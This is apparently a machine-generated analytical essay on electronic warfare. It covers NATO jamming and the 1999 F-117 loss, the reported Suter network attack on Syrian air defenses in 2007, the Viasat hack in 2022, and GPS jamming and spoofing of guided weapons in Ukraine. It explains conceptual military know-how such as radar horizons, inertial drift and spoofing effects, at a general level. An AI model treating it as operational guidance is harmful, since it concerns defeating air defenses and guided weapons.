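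Mihajlovic rejects much of this as fantasy but confirms some of it. He says the battery's first warning came from amateur radio operators, and that a Serbian signals unit followed the stealth flights by listening to talkative tanker crews and fighter patrols. At 19:58 that evening the unit told the air defense operations center that at least five F-117s were flying, but nobody told the missile crews. If that is right, intercepted communications contributed little to this shot, and the crew didn't know it was firing at a stealth aircraft.

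Accounts of the jamming support differ more. NATO relied on the EA-6B Prowler, a US Navy and Marine Corps jamming aircraft, which mainly jammed early-warning radars such as the P-18. Lambeth reports allegations that a Prowler supporting the F-117 was 80 to 100 miles away and out of line with the radars that threatened the F-117. F-16CJs, fighters that carry anti-radiation missiles, had allegedly returned to base before the shootdown.

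*Stealth Down*, Simpson's book about the loss and the rescue, says that the F-117s went in without Prowler jammers that night. Simpson cites Colonel Daniel Zoerb, who led the Air Force's investigation, as saying that commanders had diverted the jammers and the F-16CJs to deal with another threat. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who ran the air campaign, told Simpson that he had agreed to move them without a full picture, and accepted most of the blame. *Airborne Electronic Warfare* (Bolkcom, 2001), a report for the US Congress, says that jamming or other suppression apparently protected every strike on Serbian targets.

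These versions conflict less than they seem to. A diverted Prowler could well have ended up 80 miles away, and a generous analyst could still count it as support. But at that distance and out of line with the radars, it probably gave Zelko little protection. Short's admission deserves some weight because it reflected badly on him. Still, nobody can know whether a closer jammer would have saved the aircraft. The other seven F-117s in Zelko's wave returned.

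### A defense that kept quiet

Serbian crews scattered their batteries before the first strikes and left their radars off almost all the time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Balkan Air War*. NATO had expected them to fight with their radars on, as Iraqi crews had in 1991. Lambeth traces the Serbian method to Iraqi crews, who developed it under American and British patrols after 1991. Serbian battalion commanders also had the authority to fire on their own judgment, according to a history article by Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and tests US Air Force equipment. Their batteries could therefore disperse and still fire when an aircraft came close.

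Crews that used their radar typically transmitted for about 20 seconds and then shut it down. The main American anti-radiation missile, the HARM, quickly loses its guidance when the radar shuts down, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electronic Warfare Is Dragging* explains. NATO fired at least 743 HARMs. Aircrews fired more than half of these preemptively, before a radar had come on, hoping to keep it off or hit it as soon as it transmitted. In the final week of the war, NATO could confirm that it had destroyed only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. Admiral Leighton Smith, who had commanded NATO forces in Bosnia, compared the work to "digging out potatoes one at a time".

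| | Total | SA-6 | SA-3 | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian missile launches reported | 815 | 477 | 188 | 150, mostly heat-seeking |
| HARMs fired, by target | 743 | 389 | 208 | 146, mostly early-warning radars |

The number of batteries destroyed is a poor measure of suppression, however, because a HARM that misses still succeeds if the crew switches off its radar and the bombers get through. The Serbian crews fired most of their larger missiles without radar guidance, and Lambeth reports that perhaps a third of all launches were guided. The crews fired more than 800 missiles and shot down two aircraft, the F-117 and an F-16. The SA-6 batteries fired the most missiles, but Air Force Materiel Command credits them with no kills.

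Radar silence protected the Serbian batteries but left them unable to aim accurately. To shoot down more aircraft, they would have had to transmit for longer, and they would have lost radars and crews as a result. Serbian commanders could wait partly because NATO was doing little damage to their army in Kosovo. Lambeth credits a RAND colleague, John Stillion, with the point that heavier losses on the ground would have forced them to use their missiles more aggressively. NATO would then have destroyed more batteries and probably lost more aircraft.

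The surviving missiles still hampered NATO. Most of its fighters stayed above 15,000 feet for most of the campaign, though mainly to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles, which don't depend on large radars that NATO could jam. The larger missiles reached as high as 50,000 feet, so surveillance aircraft flew in less useful orbits to stay out of range. NATO committed 48 F-16CJs, 30 Prowlers and other aircraft to suppressing air defenses, and American crews used 1,479 towed decoys. Escort missions left fewer sorties for bombing, although Lambeth notes that NATO had so few approved targets at any one time that this mattered less than it might have.

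Jamming helped, but it had limits. When NATO jammed the early-warning radars, some missile crews had to switch on their fire-control radars, which exposed them to HARMs. But Serbia's network often got around the jamming by sending tracks through buried cables from radars in the north to batteries in the south, so a crew could receive warning without using a radar nearby. NATO also never gave permission to bomb the most troublesome early-warning radars, which were in Montenegro. Speed, which advocates of electronic warfare tend to discount, mattered for jamming too, because the Prowler was too slow to keep up with the strike aircraft and so protected them less well.

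### Reports of network attack

General John Jumper, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, later confirmed that offensive computer warfare was first used as a precision weapon during the war, as part of wider information operations against the Serbian defenses. He did not describe a particular operation or its result, and little else is on the record. He spoke of getting into a modern missile system and telling it "that it is a refrigerator and not a radar" as something the United States ought to work toward.

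Lambeth also cites unnamed sources in the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, who said that American operators had put viruses and deceptive messages into Serbian computers and microwave links, and had inserted false targets that matched what the controllers expected to see. Intelligence officers reportedly sometimes objected to attacks on systems that were supplying them with information. Lambeth thinks it unlikely that anyone got malicious code into the missile radars themselves.

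He suggests that these operations might help explain why the radars were so quiet. Fear of the HARM explains this without any hacking, and crews who switched on their radars for 20 seconds and then shut them down were plainly in control of their equipment. The number of missiles fired also rose from week to week early in the war. American operators may well have misled some controllers, but no public evidence links a network attack to a prevented missile launch or a saved aircraft.

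### Jammers for stealth aircraft

The loss of one F-117 does not show that stealth was ineffective. For the first 58 days, NATO sent only F-117s and B-2 stealth bombers against downtown Belgrade, where the missile threat was worst. The B-2 flew 49 sorties, and by all accounts no radar tracked it. Lambeth treats that record with caution because nearly every B-2 mission had jamming support and Serbia lacked the best missiles then on sale. An SA-3 missile also lightly damaged a second F-117.

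The campaign's raw loss rates are weak evidence against the F-117, though its rate looks much worse than that of conventional aircraft. Mihajlovic says the Serbian signals unit identified 279 F-117 sorties. If that is roughly right, NATO lost one F-117 in about 280 sorties, and one conventional aircraft in some 9,000 strike sorties. But the conventional aircraft stayed away from the targets that the F-117s were attacking, and one loss in each group is too few to compare.

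The Air Force nevertheless changed its practice. Its leaders had argued in the early 1990s that stealth aircraft could do without jammers and escorts, and it had retired its own jamming aircraft. Rentfrow (2001), in *Electronic Combat Support for an Expeditionary Air Force*, reports that after the loss, commanders required electronic support for every strike package entering hostile airspace, including stealth aircraft. Rentfrow was a naval officer who flew in Prowler jamming aircraft, so he had a stake in the argument, but his deployment figures show that the Prowler fleet was strained. At the peak of the war, 26 Prowlers, nearly a third of those in service, were supporting it. The Navy then moved the jamming squadron from its carrier in Japan to fill a gap in Saudi Arabia, which left no jamming squadron for a crisis in Korea. In the long run, Lambeth preferred stealthier aircraft and unmanned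 ones, which would reduce the need for suppression.

A quarter of a century later, the United States still pairs stealth aircraft with jammers, as it did over Caracas, and its allies still depend on it for jamming. Bronk finds in his 2025 study that the US Navy's Growlers, which succeeded the Prowler, provide almost all of NATO's capacity to jam radars on behalf of other aircraft. The Growler flies like a fighter, so it can keep up with the aircraft it protects. The US Air Force still asks for Growlers in high-threat areas, even where it has F-35s and F-22s. However, the Navy has only five land-based squadrons, and it once tried to stop funding them until Congress intervened. If crises in Europe and Asia coincided, these squadrons would be among the American forces most likely to leave Europe. Germany's planned replacement won't be ready before the early 2030s.

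Bronk doesn't think any one European country can fill the gap alone. He recommends a jamming squadron that NATO members would pay for and crew together, as they already do with radar aircraft. He also wants Europe to buy small air-launched jammers, such as the American MALD-J and the British SPEAR EW, that fly toward the enemy's radars ahead of the aircraft they protect. Finally, he proposes cheap drones that would circle over hostile territory and jam from close by. Most would be slow propeller aircraft, so air forces would need new ways to launch them and to time their arrival with the jets'. Bronk bases his case on interviews and on exercises he watched, in which F-35s used their own jammers to good effect. The details are classified, however, and exercises can't show how a real Russian defense would respond.

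## Syria, 2007, and Ukraine, 2022: two attacks on military networks

American operators reportedly got into Serbia's air defense network in 1999, but nobody has shown that this saved an aircraft. Advocates of network attack more often cite an Israeli raid on Syria in September 2007, when eight non-stealth jets bombed a nuclear reactor far inside the country and all returned. Skeptics cite Ukraine, where Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded in February 2022 and still failed to take Kyiv. The Syrian raid is more impressive, but much less of it is publicly documented.

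### The raid on Al Kibar

Syria was building a reactor to make plutonium at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. Israel wanted to destroy it before Syria loaded the fuel, because bombing it after that could have spread radiation. Israeli officials admitted in October 2007 that their air force had struck in Syria, but they did not name the target or give an official account of the raid, Operation Outside the Box, until March 2018. In that account, reported in Defense News' *Just declassified how an Israeli operation derailed Syria's nuclear weapons drive* (2018), four F-15Is and four F-16Is took off late on 5 September 2007 and returned to base by 2:30 the next morning. Ynet's *Israel confirms attacking Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* puts the bombing between 12:40 and 12:53.

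Press accounts from that week differ on the takeoff time, the air bases and the weight of the bombs, which ranges from 17 to 24 tons. Heller (2018), in *Israeli military confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site in 2007*, lists eight F-15s and no F-16s. The disagreement over the route matters more. Ynet reports that the jets flew north over the Mediterranean and then east along the Syrian-Turkish border. The War Zone's *Israel Details Long Secret Raid On Syrian Nuclear Reactor* describes them crossing Lebanon and nearly the whole length of Syria before leaving through Turkey. The border route would have kept them well away from Damascus, and it fits better with reports that Israel attacked a Syrian radar near that border.

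One of the pilots told Arutz Sheva, an Israeli news outlet, that they flew very close to the ground so that enemy radars would not detect them, and climbed only to release their bombs. Low flight works because radar waves travel in nearly straight lines while the earth curves away beneath them. The greatest distance in kilometers at which a radar can see an aircraft is roughly

d ≈ 4.1 (√h₁ + √h₂)

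where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the aircraft and the antenna in meters. An antenna 10 meters up can see an aircraft at 10,000 meters from about 420 km away. If the aircraft is at 100 meters, the distance falls to 54 km, and hills reduce it further. At 900 km/h, that gives the radar crew less than four minutes before the aircraft is overhead, and a radar well to one side of the route never sees it at all. Low flight had exposed Israeli aircraft to anti-aircraft guns over the Golan in 1973, but the reactor stood in the desert, far from any large town, and the jets came at night.

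### How Suter reportedly worked

Four weeks after the raid, David Fulghum of the trade magazine *Aviation Week* offered a more exotic explanation in *Why Syria's Air Defenses Failed to Detect Israelis* (2007). He cited American industry and retired military officials who said that Israel had used a technology like Suter, a program that BAE Systems had developed for the US Air Force to attack air defense networks from the air.

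Suter reportedly came in three versions. Suter 1 let its operators see what enemy radar operators saw. Suter 2 let them take over as the network's administrator and turn its sensors away from approaching aircraft. Suter 3, which the United States tested in 2006, gave them access to the links to mobile weapons, such as launchers for ballistic and surface-to-air missiles.

*Israel Shows Electronic Prowess* (Fulghum, Wall and Butler, 2007) describes how an American EC-130 Compass Call, a large electronic attack aircraft, got into enemy networks by sending streams of data into their antennas. An RC-135 Rivet Joint, a listening aircraft, then monitored enemy signals to check that the data was having the intended effect. Israel had reportedly given two types of modified Gulfstream business jet the same ability in time for its 2006 war in Lebanon.

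No public account describes Suter working against a national air defense before 2007. Fulghum and Barrie (2007), in *A Closer Look at Israel's Syria Raid*, wrote that the United States had at least tested Suter in Iraq and Afghanistan, most likely against insurgents' communications. They added that nobody outside the operation knew which electronic methods Israel had combined over Syria.

### Jamming, hacking or a hidden switch

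The fullest account of what happened to the radars came in November 2007 from Fulghum, Wall and Butler, whose sources said that the United States monitored Syria's electronic emissions during the raid. Israel first hit a single radar site at Tall al-Abyad, near the Turkish border, with electronic attack and precision bombs. Almost immediately, according to US intelligence analysts, the entire Syrian radar system went off the air and stayed off during the raid. The analysts attributed this partly to "brute-force jamming", but also believed that Israel had entered the network, both by radio from the air and through links between computers.

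The simplest explanation would be that Israel used only jamming and bombing. It had used both in Lebanon in 1982, and losing one border radar would open a gap for low-flying jets. The *Sunday Times* report summarized in Mahnaimi (2007), *Israeli Jets Foiled Russian Radar in Syria*, credits an electronic warfare system that the F-15Is operated with specialist aircraft over the Mediterranean. But bombing one radar doesn't explain why the others went quiet, if they did.

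A network attack could explain the silence, but not in the way Suter supposedly worked. Suter's operators would want the enemy's radars to stay on and show a false or harmless picture, because the radar crews would know something was wrong if their network went dead. Israel may have deceived some radars and shut down others, though this isn't in the published accounts. American listeners could tell that the radars had stopped transmitting, but not necessarily why. Syrian crews who had just heard that a radar site was under attack might have switched off their own radars, as Serbian crews did in 1999 for fear of anti-radiation missiles.

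The third explanation is a hidden switch in the hardware. Adee (2008), in *The Hunt for the Kill Switch*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, traces it to bloggers who guessed that commercial chips in a Syrian radar contained a "backdoor" that Israel could trigger with a coded signal. An anonymous American defense contractor told the magazine that a European chip maker had recently built remote kill switches into its processors and that French defense companies had used them. The magazine could not confirm this, and the claim concerned French equipment, not Syrian radars. Fulghum and Barrie describe Syria's air defenses as mostly aging Soviet missiles and radars, which are unlikely to have contained recent European chips. A few newer or upgraded systems might have, but nobody has produced such a chip as evidence.

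### How good the evidence is

Nearly all the evidence for a network attack comes from anonymous officials who spoke to one magazine in the autumn of 2007. Some of them had an argument to advance, since the US officials who discussed the raid also criticized the Pentagon for being slow to put cyberwarfare into service. The early reports were also based on little information. Fulghum's first article, citing Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, identified the target as a construction site at Tall al-Abyad, more than 100 km from the reactor. The sources who explained how the jets got past Syrian air defenses may not have known how far into the country the jets had flown.

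Pinchas Buchris, the director general of Israel's defense ministry, said on the record that he had doubted network attack technology five years earlier, and added, "But we did it." His remark suggests that Israel had the capability, but he did not say that Israel had used it in Syria.

The defenses around the reactor may also have been thin. A retired military official told *Aviation Week* that Syria had kept the site too secret to assign it enough air defenses. This fits Ynet's report that the few people who knew about the project sent each other sealed envelopes by messenger, and that Israel worried Assad would bring in anti-aircraft weapons if he learned that it had found the reactor. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, told Defense News that he "wasn't worried about operational success", only about starting a war. His confidence may have come from a secret weapon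 or simply from a low opinion of the defenses.

The jets left through Turkish airspace, and Turkish authorities reportedly learned of this only after some jets had dropped their fuel tanks. The War Zone takes the failure of both Syria and Turkey to notice the jets as a sign that electronic warfare played an essential part. But flying low at night may have been enough, since none of these accounts describes Israel hacking Turkish radars. Syria may also have detected the jets. Its news agency said the next day that Syria had driven the aircraft away, and its ambassador to the United Nations said that its air defenses had fired on them. Syria had reason to save face, but the claim that it never detected the jets comes from its enemies.

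Syria's air defenses kept failing long after 2007. Israel Defense's *What Stands Behind the Failure of the Syrian Air-Defense Systems?* reports that during many later raids they had shot down only one Israeli fighter, with an old S-200 missile. Weak equipment and crews would explain this record better than a single exploit, which Syria and its Russian suppliers had years to find and fix.

Israel's 2018 acknowledgment confirmed the target, the squadrons that took part and the result. Defense News' detailed report of the release mentions neither jamming nor a network attack, and The War Zone noted that much about the mission remained classified. The air force commander had ordered the crews to destroy the target, lose no aircraft and keep a "low signature" as far as possible. He was probably referring to secrecy rather than radar, because he next said that nobody should connect the attack with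 Israel, at least at first. Ynet uses the same phrase for keeping the raid quiet so that Assad would not feel forced to retaliate.

Later writers have often treated the 2007 reports as established fact. CCDCOE's *Operation Orchard/Outside the Box (2007)*, from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia, says the attack temporarily disrupted the entire Syrian radar system, but its source is Fulghum's reporting. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, is skeptical of network attack in Ukraine, but his *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) also says that a cyber operation against Syria's air defenses helped the Israeli jets. Neither account adds new evidence. Jamming and an attack on the border radar are probable, a network attack is possible, and the kill switch is speculation.

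Stolen data may have mattered more than any attack on the radars. According to a *New Yorker* article that Ynet and The War Zone cite, Israeli agents in Vienna copied photographs of the reactor in March 2007 from the laptop of Syria's atomic energy chief. Israel has not confirmed the story, but it had photographs from inside the building, and they left its leaders in little doubt about the target.

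### The attack on Viasat

The attack on Ukraine's satellite communications is much better documented than the 2007 attack in Syria, because its victims included a publicly traded American company and tens of thousands of ordinary customers. Viasat owns KA-SAT, a satellite that provides broadband internet in Europe and the Middle East. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, hackers from Russian military intelligence flooded part of KA-SAT's network with traffic, which made it hard for many modems to stay online. They also broke into the system that manages customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory.

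Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) says the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The company said the modems were not permanently unusable, but restarting them did not help. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said the modems "had to go back to the factory", according to Gulf Today's *Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine* (2022). Just Security's *AcidRain Malware and Viasat Network Downtime in Ukraine* reports that Viasat sent out 30,000 replacements.

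Most of the disruption fell outside Ukraine. In Germany, the operators of 5,800 wind turbines could no longer monitor or control them remotely, though the turbines kept running. The attack also disrupted emergency services in France, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. One person interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022) argued that the disruption to the turbines gave the European Union a pretext to react. Jamming Ukrainian radios near Kyiv would have been much less likely to provide such a pretext, because it would not have cut off customers in Germany.

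### What Ukraine's forces lost

Ukrainian military and police units used KA-SAT, according to government contracts that Reuters reviewed. In March 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". Many journalists and analysts took him to mean military communications.

In September 2022, Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that the hack had not significantly affected Ukrainian military communications. He said the armed forces relied mainly on land lines and used satellite links only as a backup. In *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, Zetter reports that she checked her recording of the March briefing and found that Zhora had not specified the military. His agency had also said it had no information that the hack worsened communications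 within the military.

Some of Zetter's readers objected that land lines don't reach soldiers at the front, who would have needed satellites once Russia jammed their radios. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military told her that it had too few Viasat terminals for their loss to matter much, and that mobile phone service never went down. Both could be right if headquarters stayed in touch while a few forward units lost their last link.

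Front-line units did lose contact. Colonel Leonid Khoda, who commanded Ukraine's 1st Tank Brigade, told the *Washington Post* that "Military communications were completely paralyzed". But the officers who described this blamed jamming and did not mention Viasat. Bateman thinks it plausible that the hack made matters worse, since troops under fire may not have known why a link had failed. He also warns that most of the sources have a stake in how the hack's effects are judged. Ukraine wants to appear resilient, Viasat wants to avoid looking careless, and the technology companies that defended Ukraine's networks want credit for it. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, concludes that the hack had limited impact on military and police communications.

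The first terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, reached Ukraine four days after the attack, while some Viasat modems were still offline more than two weeks after it. Viasat blocked further attempts to interfere with its service, which continued until at least the end of March, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

### The case against network attack as a decisive weapon

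A single well-known attack proves little either way, so Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, looked at the overall pattern. In what they describe as the first quantitative study of the subject, they compared event data on cyber attacks and physical violence from the early years of the war in Ukraine, which began in 2014, and from Syria's civil war. If hacking helps troops, the fighting should change after cyber attacks, but they found little or no effect. Hackers on both sides had trouble even responding to battlefield events.

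Such a study can count only attacks that became known, so it could easily miss a secret intrusion like the one Israel may have carried out in 2007. A pattern across many attacks could also hide one that worked very well for a single night. The study is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that routine hacking helps an army win battles than against the idea that a single intrusion can succeed.

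Bateman used a different method to reach a similar conclusion about the first nine months of the full-scale invasion, comparing the known effects of Russian hacking with those of missiles, shells and jamming on the same kinds of target.

| Target in Ukraine, 2022 | Network attacks | Physical attacks and jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military equipment | No publicly known disruption | 400 tanks and 700 artillery systems lost by June, according to Kyiv |
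| Military communications | One disruption, of Viasat modems, lasting days to weeks | Repeated, intense jamming of radio and satellite links |
| Telecom providers, to 1 May | 5 disruptions | 21 disruptions, including some from war-related financial problems |
| Electric power, to early November | No known outages; two failed attempts | Repeated blackouts, affecting up to millions of people |
| Other targets, to late June | About 50 organizations hit by destructive attacks | 3,654 missile strikes |

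Bateman acknowledges that a missile strike and a deleted database are not equivalent units, but he judges the physical damage to be several orders of magnitude greater for almost every kind of target. The table also separates jamming from hacking, which people who favor electronics over platforms often combine. Jamming badly hurt Ukrainian forces in the battle for Kyiv and grounded many of their drones, while hacking is not known to have stopped any Ukrainian weapon.

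Russia also could not sustain its early pace of cyber attacks. Microsoft counted 22 organizations under destructive cyber attack in the first week of the war, about three a week over the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. Russia used eight to ten families of destructive software in the first few months, a large share of all known families, but Microsoft saw no new variants between early April and late June. Hackers need time to get into new networks and write new tools, whereas Russia already had missiles and shells stockpiled over decades.

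Russian hackers faced several disadvantages in this war. Ukraine had spent years improving its cybersecurity and had help from some of the world's most capable companies and governments. Much of its military equipment was Soviet-made and had little or no network connection to attack. Russia also divided its effort by continuing to hack other countries. A military that links all its sensors and weapons would offer hackers more ways in, so Ukraine is a poor guide to how such a force would fare.

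Some officials and analysts think the skeptics go too far. David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO intelligence officials, argued in April 2022 that cyber operations had been Russia's biggest military success to date, though the invasion was going so badly that this was a modest claim. CNA (2023), an American research organization, found that experts still disagreed on how to judge the evidence more than a year and a half into the war. Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* agrees with the skeptics that most of the operations were strategically inconsequential, but it lists exceptions, including the Viasat attack, sabotage of the power grid in 2022 that is missing from Bateman's count, and an attack that caused a catastrophic outage at the phone company Kyivstar in 2023.

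### Short raids and long wars

Supporters of network attack can reply that Ukraine is the wrong test, because an air raid needs the defenses to fail for a few hours at most. At Al Kibar, Israel bombed the target within about a quarter of an hour, and its jets were home within a few hours, so a network attack that worked for one night would have been enough. In Ukraine, the defenders had months to replace modems, restore data and repair the flaws that Russia had exploited.

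Bateman largely accepts this. He thinks militaries can usefully concentrate cyber operations in a surprise opening attack, and that the United States and Israel have used them to help strike high-value targets. He suggests that a force with limited capacity might attack in short waves, timed to match physical strikes, and then rebuild its tools and its access to enemy networks. The 2025 network attack on Iranian air defenses fits this pattern better than anything Russia did in Ukraine.

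The 2022 case weakens the reply, because Russia also chose when to attack and timed the Viasat attack to the hour. That attack may have helped Russian troops in the first days around Kyiv, but there is no public measure of how much. The raid on Al Kibar fits the reply best, but it is uncertain whether that raid involved a network attack.

How long an effect lasts also depends on what the victim can use instead. Ukraine began receiving Starlink terminals within days of losing KA-SAT. Russian forces also came to depend on Starlink, using thousands of terminals illicitly, until Ukraine had them disabled in 2026. Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence Says Ukraine Regained Territory After Cutting Off Russia's Illegal Starlink* reports that a US defense intelligence assessment found this disrupted Russian command and contributed to a Ukrainian advance that retook about 400 square kilometers. Mykhailo Fedorov,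 a Ukrainian minister, gave part of the credit to medium-range strike drones. Cutting off the enemy's communications did affect the fighting this time, but Ukraine did it by getting the service switched off rather than by hacking the terminals.

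## Ukraine, 2022 to 2026: misleading guided shells and ballistic missiles

In 2022, Russian jamming hurt Ukraine's forces more than Russian hacking did. From early 2023, it also made guided weapons from Ukraine's allies less accurate. Ukraine has since used similar methods against Russian missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound. If a ground transmitter can make such a missile miss its target, speed protects a weapon much less than its buyers assumed. The evidence is better for Russia's successes, which Ukraine recorded as its own failures, than for Ukraine's.

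### How a weapon keeps track of its position

Many guided shells, bombs and missiles combine inertial and satellite navigation. Inertial sensors measure every acceleration and turn since launch, and a computer adds them up to estimate the weapon's position. The sensors need no outside signal, so nobody can jam them, but their small errors accumulate. A satellite receiver corrects the estimate with regular position fixes.

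Inertial errors grow quickly without those fixes. If an accelerometer's reading is wrong by a constant amount a, then after t seconds the position is wrong by

error = ½ a t²

An accelerometer error of a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity, or about 0.01 m/s², puts the weapon 4.5 meters off after 30 seconds and 450 meters off after five minutes. The harm from jamming therefore depends on the quality of the sensors and how long the weapon flies without a fix.

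Published figures for accuracy without satellite navigation vary widely. The JDAM, an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, can hit within 5 meters of its target with GPS and within 30 meters without it, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*. *Can Ukraine Jam Russian Ballistic Missiles?*, from missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann's newsletter Missile Matters, estimates that the export version of Russia's Iskander ballistic missile has a typical error of up to 200 meters over 300 km on inertial sensors alone. Modern missiles of this kind get within 5 to 10 meters with satellite fixes. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* gives a drift of about 2,000 meters per 100 km, 30 times the Iskander estimate per kilometer. That figure probably describes cheap drones, which have poorer sensors and take far longer to cover 100 km than a ballistic missile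 does.

Jamming satellite navigation forces the weapon to rely on its inertial sensors. This takes little power because satellite signals are faint. By RUSI's figures, the signal from a 10-kilowatt Russian jammer 30 km away would be more than ten million times stronger than the GPS signal, with no hill in between.

Spoofing can cause a larger miss than jamming. The receiver accepts a false position, and the weapon steers to correct an error that doesn't exist. The miss can be as large as the false correction. Jamming alone can explain why a ballistic missile lands 100 meters from its target, but a miss of many kilometers suggests spoofing or a broken missile.

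The US military's encrypted GPS signal is hard to imitate, but encryption doesn't make it stronger. An electronic warfare expert told RUSI that a powerful enough jammer could still overpower it, and an attacker might record the genuine signal and rebroadcast it in altered form.

### Shells and bombs that began to miss

In May 2024 the *Washington Post* reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of Western weapons (article reprinted in the *Sun Journal*). Ukraine's military command wrote the assessments between fall 2023 and April 2024 and shared them with its allies in the hope of getting the weapons fixed, so it had reason to stress the failures but also to diagnose them correctly.

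| Weapon | Results in the Ukrainian assessments |
|---|---|
| Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell | Over 50% hit their targets in early 2023, under 10% some months later |
| JDAM bombs, introduced in February 2023 | Misses of 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile within weeks; hit rate lowest in July, but over 60% for much of the year |
| GBU-39, a small guided bomb that aircraft drop, received from November 2023 | Nearly 90% hit |

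The assessments attributed Excalibur's decline to GPS jamming. Their early figure came from direct observation, but they reported that Ukrainian gunners later fired far fewer shells and that nobody saw where many of those landed, so the final success rate is uncertain. Gunners were also giving up on Excalibur because each shell needed time-consuming calculations and programming.

Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* cites data reported by the *New York Times* on nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells that Ukraine fired from American M777 howitzers between December 2022 and August 2023. This period matches that of the decline in the assessments. The large number of shells makes luck an unlikely explanation for the weapon's early success, but it doesn't make up for the lack of observed shots at the end.

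Jamming probably caused much of Excalibur's decline, but perhaps not all of it. The *Post* reported that other Western guided shells also became less effective, including some that don't use GPS, and that nobody could say why. Russian troops may have learned to hide or move their equipment, or Ukrainian crews may have been firing at harder targets.

### Why satellite-guided weapons fared differently

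All three weapons in the table use GPS, so their results must differ for other reasons, one of which is whether anyone fixed them. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved JDAM guidance in May 2023, and the bombs remained useful even though Russia stepped up its jamming over the summer. Ukrainian officials say they reported the Excalibur problem and got no response, and that the United States later stopped sending the shells. A US defense official denied that the Pentagon had been slow and said some fixes had taken only hours or days.

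The weapons also differ in how accurate they remain without satellite signals. A shell's sensors have to survive being fired from a gun, and a shell aimed at a vehicle has to land very close to it. A 500-pound bomb can miss by a little more and still be effective, but the worst JDAM misses were about 40 times the published 30-meter error for the bomb's inertial guidance. The version sent to Ukraine can glide for up to 80 km, so it may have flown without a satellite signal for longer than that figure assumes. Russian jammers also disrupted the navigation of some Ukrainian aircraft, which could have given the bombs a wrong starting position. Spoofing is another possible cause of the misses.

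The GBU-39's figure may partly reflect how new the bomb was to Russia. Russia needed only weeks to find the JDAM's weakness, and it had faced the GBU-39 for about five months when the last assessments came out. According to the documents, the bomb did well because its small size makes it harder for Russian defenses to detect and intercept. That would help it survive the flight, but it wouldn't protect its GPS receiver. A version that Ukraine launched from the ground with a rocket did badly, so the bomb's success apparently depended on how it reached the target as well as on its electronics. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of weapons buying, said that an adapted weapon had failed because of jamming and other tactical and logistical problems, and outside experts took him to mean the ground-launched version.

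Ukrainian officials disagreed about how badly jamming had affected HIMARS, the American rocket launcher that had destroyed Russian depots and command posts in 2022. One senior officer said that jamming had made it "completely ineffective" by the second year. Kyiv's official view was that the rockets still worked but could miss by 50 feet or more, enough for a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge to land in the water. Crews began sending drones to destroy known jammers before firing the rockets. Ukraine also asked for older unguided cluster rockets, which do not use satellite signals.

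### Lima against the Kinzhal

Ukraine's best-known electronic defense against Russian missiles is Lima, a network of jamming and spoofing stations. The Ukrainian company Cascade Systems makes it, and a military unit called Night Watch operates it. Cascade has delivered more than 400 stations since July 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru*. When Lima is on, navigation apps in Kyiv often place their users in Lima, Peru. Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026) describes taxi apps that plot routes across Europe and South America for a trip across town. These errors show that Lima spoofs satellite signals, but its effect on missiles is harder to demonstrate.

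Russia has advertised the Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from aircraft, as impossible to stop. Night Watch officers told the *Wall Street Journal* that in November 2025 Lima fed false coordinates to a Kinzhal, which swerved so sharply that it broke apart, according to NV's *Ukraine manages to intercept Russian ballistic missiles with cheaper Lima EW* (2026). This is physically plausible because aerodynamic force rises with the square of speed. A hypersonic missile's speed could therefore help the defender by making the missile break apart in a turn that a slow drone would survive.

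Trench Art reported that the unit claimed about a dozen Kinzhals in two weeks at the time. Its author disclosed having done paid work for a company in the same field. On 10 November, a Russian military blogger published satellite images of craters from Kinzhal strikes, with misses of up to 144 meters, according to a magazine article that MEXC reposted. The manufacturer says that half of all Kinzhals land within 10 meters of their target. The blogger had no obvious reason to help Ukraine, so the images are good evidence that Kinzhals were missing. But a miss of 144 meters is about what inertial sensors would produce without satellite fixes, so it supports jamming more than the claim that the missiles were given a false position in Peru.

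The claims had grown by April 2026, when the commander of Night Watch, who uses the call sign Alchemist, said in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* that 58 of 59 Kinzhals had missed. Cascade supplied a video of one falling harmlessly in a rural area. Maksym Skoretsky, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, confirmed the figure, and the air force had recorded few successful Kinzhal strikes in the preceding months. In November the *New York Times* reported a total of 62, of which 33 had broken up in flight, according to 24 Канал's *Сбились с курса на 12 000 км* (2026).

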